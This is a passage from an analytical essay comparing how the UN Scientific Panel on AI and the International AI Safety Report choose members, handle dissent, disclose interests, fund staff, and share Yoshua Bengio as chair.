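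Nationality still matters when members live abroad. Kherroubi Garcia argues that people who move abroad keep the experience they grew up with, and some members also keep professional ties to their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

Envoy makes the stronger claim that over two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. If the North means Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel, 19 members (48%) are northern by listed nationality and 21 are southern. The claim is true only if at least eight of those 21 also hold a northern nationality, which can't be checked from the UN's list because it gives only one nationality for each member. However, 28 members (70%) work in the North. The IPCC's latest author teams show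 a smaller gap between workplace and nationality, perhaps because AI research is concentrated in fewer countries than climate research is.

The cap on affiliations has similar limits. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, so neither could have had a third. But Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The cap allowed this because each works for a different firm: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. They are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so none of them counted toward the limit on Americans either.

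Four seats out of forty do not give companies control, and the members who hold them know things about current systems that few academics can know. Still, Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, and notes that some of the firms are accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. More than four members also have commercial ties. Román Orús is chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, and several others run or co-founded smaller firms.

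The panel's members vary less in discipline than in nationality. Kherroubi Garcia found that most come from computer science and engineering. The exceptions he counted were two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, seems to be the only economist, although the panel has a working group on AI's economic effects.

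### The co-chairs and the rule on dissent

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Governments and the Secretary-General had no vote, whereas the IPCC's member states elect its Chair. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for work that included exposing disinformation on social media.

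The resolution gave the members almost no rules of procedure, so they wrote their own while drafting a report due in July. Bengio described their process to the Assembly on 19 June, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. The members chose seven themes together, and each member ranked the working groups they wanted to join. At a meeting in Madrid in April, they discussed what to do if one person rejected a conclusion that the others accepted. They decided that each member would review the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would record any refusal at the end. No member could veto the majority's view, and in the end all of them signed off.

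This rule prevents one person from blocking a finding, which protects the panel from a member who might act for a government or company. It is less useful for showing readers where experts disagree, because someone with doubts about three paragraphs would probably bargain over the wording rather than reject the whole report. Ressa told the Assembly that forty people who have to agree "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In the published text, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point, but it does not identify the points in dispute.

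### Interests, money and staff

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the public could not see any declarations of interest from individual members. The report named as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but it gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind. The researchers wrote that this was not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

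The United Nations says members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Ressa told the Assembly that members do so continuously and raise worries about undue influence among themselves, and that the panel limits who can see its documents and attend its meetings. These safeguards are real, but the public has to trust members to police one another. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN Panel also keeps its forms confidential but has not announced such a committee, so its known arrangements are weaker than the IPCC's.

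The UN also says that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This settles whether governments can filter the text as they do in the IPCC's line-by-line approval, which critics had called unclear. The report had already stated in its opening pages that the panel had full discretion over the content. Its closing pages add that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a member can have a conflict of interest without receiving instructions, because a company's researcher can work out unaided which findings would hurt the company.

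The panel takes donations because the resolution provided no new money and required the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources. At Guterres's February press conference, a journalist asked how the UN could do that when it was running out of money, and Guterres replied that he was sure funding would become available. In June, Bengio asked the assembled governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. So members seek money from some of the governments they advise. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the contributions so that nobody can link one donor's money to one piece of work.

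They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which they place inside ODET, an office with policy aims of its own. That description is only partly accurate, because although ODET's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, other UN bodies supply much of the staff, as governments had wanted. Of the 21 people the report lists, nine, including Gill, are from ODET, five are from ITU or UNESCO, and the rest are from elsewhere in the UN. The three who helped to edit and draft already have a partial firewall, since they answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

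Two thirds of the staff listed as serving the Panel's members come from ODET, ITU and UNESCO. The critics do not mention that these bodies also helped choose the members by screening applicants. One innocent explanation is that these are the parts of the UN that know about AI. But a member who hopes for a second term, if the UN allows one, may hesitate to disagree with offices that could review the next application.

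Tucker and colleagues also criticized the report's content. They found that it gave prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, at the expense of harms from systems already in use, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes a similar point about Bengio and argues that the report's definition of AI reflects his outlook. If these critics are right, the choice of members shaped the findings without anyone interfering. However, the report also has sections on languages, children's safety and human rights, and the most advanced systems may deserve the attention they received. An account of how the panel ranked its topics would help readers decide, but Bengio's description of the working groups explains only how members divided up the work.

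It is also unclear who took part in the drafting. At the June briefing, the European Union asked for safeguards to keep members' employers out of internal deliberations, and Britain asked how panelists and non-panelists had shared the writing. After publication, Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, announced that several people from its community had contributed to the report. The report's staff list contains only UN personnel, so it does not show who these people were or what they did.

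### Since the first report

The dispute over donors returned in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a company's financial backer is looser than a job at the company, but readers cannot judge how much it matters without published amounts and declarations.

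The panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations or its operating procedures since then. Late that month, the UN's page on the members still listed the same 40 people as the July report, with biographies but no declarations. Britain had asked the members in February to agree on operating procedures and publish them. The website that carries the panel's *Preliminary Report* has pages for the members, a timeline and frequently asked questions, but none for procedures.

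The next annual report is due in May 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so the UN will have a new Secretary-General by then. Unless the Assembly changes the rule, his successor will draw up the next list of 40 before the current terms end in February 2029.

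## The International AI Safety Report: a chair picks the writers, governments name advisers

When the UN Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio as co-chair in March 2026, he had already led another international assessment of AI for more than two years. The British government chose him for that post in November 2023, while hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), a statement from the summit's last day, records that the 29 countries present and the European Union agreed to support a report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat. According to a second UK government statement from the summit, all the countries attending welcomed the initiative. Neither statement mentions another candidate for chair.

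The founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers, content and wording. He also appoints established researchers as senior advisers to guide the writers. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on the mix of people, but he can overrule it. The writers are supposed to come from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". The rules provide for no open call, outside nominations or vote, so the chair and his secretariat control nomination, selection and appointment.

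When the UK government announced these rules, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. That may be true of the standards for weighing evidence, but it is less true of how people are chosen, because governments elect the IPCC scientists who select authors.

### What the advisers may do

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country names one person, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nobody selects among the nominees, so each government in effect appoints its own panel member.

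The advisers meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and comment on drafts. If an adviser wants a sentence removed, she can propose the change, and the chair and secretariat must seek consensus among the advisers. If they fail, the chair decides. She then sees a near-final version and can ask for her disagreement to appear in a footnote or an appendix. She cannot stop publication, and the rules would let the chair keep the sentence even if every adviser wanted it removed.

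Governments have filled these seats largely with their own staff. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 33 advisers, at least 17 of whom worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation. These officials advise on the text rather than write it, which makes their number easier to reconcile with the report's independence. Panel members are also expected to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, and an official inside a ministry may be better placed to do that than a professor.

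In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio explained that he had excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. But governments nominated the advisers, and the rules gave him no power as chair to refuse Japan's choice, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

### Ireland's objection

The interim report, published in May 2024, ends with a section called "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's adviser and a senior official at its state research funder. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could reduce the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover generative AI's effects on education, public information and democracy, and the regulations that might limit the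 harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission".

Bengio printed these objections under Seoighe's name and country, without a reply, and kept the final decision on the text. If Ireland had objected to a sentence in an IPCC summary, delegates would have had to negotiate wording that everyone could accept, and readers might never have learned who objected. The interim report shows what one government's nominee disliked but not which comments the writers accepted, so the single recorded dissent is a poor measure of how much the advisers disagreed or how much they changed the text.

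Seoighe remained Ireland's adviser for the January 2025 edition, and in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) he described his role as a conduit for the country's AI experts. Neither that edition nor its successor has a section of differing views. The option seems to remain, since the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still mentions it.

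His request on human rights had little effect. Neither full edition gives rights assessments a section of their own. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), restricts its scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the UN Panel's. Bengio says this followed "extensive consultation", but under the founding rules an adviser who disagreed could only have put the disagreement on record.

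### The United States leaves the list

The counts below come from the contributor lists in each edition, except for the totals, which are the organisers' own.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Writers, including leads | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Countries naming an adviser | 30 | 30 | 29 |
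| International bodies naming an adviser | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Section of differing views | Yes, one adviser | No | No |

The United States is the country missing in 2026. It had an adviser from its Commerce Department in January 2025, and another, a lawyer from the same department, is on the British list of July 2025. The second of two short updates between editions, from November 2025, still gave the number of countries as 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), but by February Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) put it at 29.

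Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. A journalist asked the Commerce Department why, but it did not explain. The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies more broadly, since it had announced its departure from the IPCC a month earlier.

The report came out anyway, in time for that month's AI summit in India, because it did not need any government's approval. It probably lost little scientific credibility, since at least ten of its 33 writers worked at American institutions and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge. Bengio can no longer claim the support of the government with the most authority over the leading AI companies, and American officials who want to ignore the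 findings can do so without contradicting their own nominee. But the other 29 countries, including China, stayed.

### What a chair can do quickly

Bengio's team published the interim report about six months after the summit. The UN took 17 months to go from agreeing on a panel to appointing its members, but those members then wrote their first report in about four months, so people chosen by other methods can also write quickly. Having a chair pick the writers saves time mainly because governments don't have to negotiate over how to choose them.

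A chair with the final say over the text can also respond to late news. Work on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio added a note explaining what they might mean for the report's conclusions. Such a note would have been much harder to add to a text that 195 governments had approved line by line. In 2025 he also began issuing updates between annual editions, with new lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October.

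Because the team worked so quickly, it left out many important issues or covered them only briefly, as Bengio acknowledged in the interim report.

The method should also produce more coherent writing teams, since the chair can choose an expert on, say, biological weapons without having to fill a regional quota. He can also keep people who work well together, and 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had worked on the previous edition. This argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether teams chosen this way write better assessments.

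### One host and a short list of countries

The 2026 edition names 14 secretariat staff. Nine work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Everyone listed as running the process therefore works for the host government or an organisation with close ties to the chair. Bengio also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

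The organisers answer that Britain provides support but has no say over the findings. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence". Officials went further in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), saying there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because government nominees and companies commented on drafts and the writers used the comments they found helpful. The claim is more plausible if it means that neither group had control.

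The series depends on the British government continuing to pay for the staff, even if its officials never edit the text. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home, and said that talks at the UN and among national AI safety institutes would inform the choice. A year later its own institute was still the host. Researchers had suggested alternatives in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, including the network of safety institutes, the OECD and scientific organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the candidates plausible but imperfect.

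The countries with advisers are essentially those that Britain invited to Bletchley Park. They make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership, and only three (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are in Africa. Of the 31 writers listed with an institution in 2026, only Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, appears to work outside Europe and North America. By comparison, 12 of the UN Panel's 40 members work outside the Global North. Bengio and colleagues brought in reviewers from elsewhere, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Indian industry body NASSCOM, but reviewers can only comment.

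Researchers could not apply to write for the report, though Bengio invited companies and civil society to submit evidence after the interim report. Without a list of candidates, nobody can check whether he passed over better ones.

Judging roughly from the published names, the chair does not seem to have chosen only people who agree with him. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, wrote for both full editions. His frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three reports. Conflicts of interest are harder to check, because the full editions list affiliations but have no section of individual declarations, even though the founding rules call for transparency about contributors' interests.

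### The same person in both chairs

Bengio has far less power over the UN Panel than over the Safety Report. He cannot choose or remove the panel's members, he shares the chair with Maria Ressa, and any of the 40 members can refuse to sign the text. If the panel has adopted his outlook, he must have persuaded members he did not choose.

Other people also link the two bodies. Hoda Heidari, a member of the UN Panel, helped write the interim report and the first full edition. Amandeep Gill, whose UN office helped screen the panel's applicants, was the UN's adviser on both reports.

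The overlap has practical benefits. The UN Panel had to work out its own procedures, and Bengio had already led three such reports. He is also well placed to stop the two bodies from duplicating each other's work. The Safety Report now concentrates on frontier risks. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains for the UN Panel, which extend to agriculture, culture and child safety.

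This makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than it looks. Two assessments that reach the same conclusion give a government more reason to believe it only if they could easily have disagreed. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. Five months later, a UN Panel press release quoted by Xinhua gave much the same warning, that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to use it. A minister who finds this idea in both reports should not count it as two independent findings, though it could well be correct and plenty of people with no connection to Bengio hold it. The same caution applies to the emphasis on catastrophic risk that Tucker and colleagues criticised in the UN report. They said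 they did not doubt the members' integrity, and asked the panel to set out competing scientific views where its members had not reached consensus.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment recommended two separate assessments. It warned that if one organisation led both, the assessment of advanced AI could be slower, less focused and less independent. Governments now have two organisations, but the same person heads both. This has not obviously slowed the Safety Report or made it less focused, so the remaining concern is how independent the two assessments are of each other.

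Bengio's public advocacy makes this concern more pressing. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI and urged it to act. The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the chair's views. A scientist can campaign and still weigh evidence fairly, but governments that reject Bengio's conclusions may find it easier to dismiss both reports as his personal views. The Safety Report's chair would be the easier of his two posts to hand over. The founding rules set no term for it, and when Britain announced in January 2025 that he would stay on, it committed only to that year.
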